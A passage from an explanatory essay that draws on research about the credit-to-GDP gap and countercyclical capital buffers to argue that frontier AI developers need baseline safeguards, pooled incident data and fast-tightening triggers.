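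The original guide for setting it is the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares the total debt of households and businesses, as a share of the economy's yearly output, with its long-run trend. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, found that the gap rose above 9 percentage points in the three years before 24 of 30 crises, or 80 percent. But when an indicator of this kind passes its threshold, they put the chance of a crisis at around 50 percent. Some of the false alarms were correct but early, because the gap tends to signal a crisis five to seven years ahead. The results can also depend heavily on the threshold. In Britain, a threshold of 9 catches the crises of 1991 and 2007, but any threshold above 11.5 misses the one in 2007.

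Better statistical methods have not helped much. *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* (Drehmann and Yetman, 2021) compared several ways of calculating the credit gap. About 30 percent of signals were wrong with every method, so an authority that followed the gap mechanically would be wrong for about three years in ten. The best method gave one more correct quarter per decade.

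They found that a newer method performed poorly when estimated separately for each country but much better when estimated on combined data from 41 economies, perhaps because crises are so rare. A single AI developer likewise has too few incidents to calibrate a threshold, so developers would probably learn more by pooling their test results and near misses. They would first have to agree on common tests.

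The gap can also react too late, because the trend remains high for years after a boom ends. In mid-2017 Spain's gap was −50.7 points, so credit would have had to rise about 60 points relative to its trend before the gap reached 9. Danish authorities similarly concluded that credit indicators rise late in the cycle, when it may be too late to activate the buffer.

At the end of 2019, the countercyclical capital buffer averaged only 0.3 percent of risk-weighted assets across the European Union. The pandemic then brought a shock that had nothing to do with credit. Relief measures at its start freed €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area, but only €12 billion of that came from this buffer. These figures come from *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board.

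By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had decided to hold a positive buffer in normal times. Most chose a target between 0.5 and 2 percent. They told the ECB and ESRB that data arrive late, that new risks may not show up in the usual indicators, and that the 12-month notice period makes a late start dangerous. Banks can also build capital more cheaply when they are profitable and have time. Two countries mentioned inaction bias, the tendency of officials to keep waiting.

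The policy has not been tested much, since most countries adopted it after the pandemic. Some others prefer a different buffer for shocks unrelated to credit. But the argument for the policy doesn't depend on a good forecast, which is an advantage when the forecasts are wrong about three years in ten.

The same reasoning supports a minimum level of protection for every frontier AI model, whatever its test scores. This minimum might include strong security for the weights, isolated test systems and good monitoring. Triggers would add to these safeguards, and the developer would already have some protection in place if a danger appeared without warning.

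A developer could also keep staff and computing power in reserve for an emergency. This would be closer to a bank's buffer, because it is meant to be used up. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* notes that banks may be reluctant to use their buffers in a crisis unless authorities explicitly release them. A developer should therefore name in advance who can draw on the reserve.

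However, the timing of the banks' buffer would be wrong for AI safeguards. Britain cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero in March 2020, and its 2 percent rate took effect only in July 2023. This timing suits banks, which need relief quickly and can rebuild slowly. In an AI emergency, safeguards have to tighten at once and can be loosened later. If developers got a year's notice of every stricter requirement and used all of it, the total lag in the earlier example would grow from 6 months to 18, and the highest safe trigger would fall from 48 to 24.
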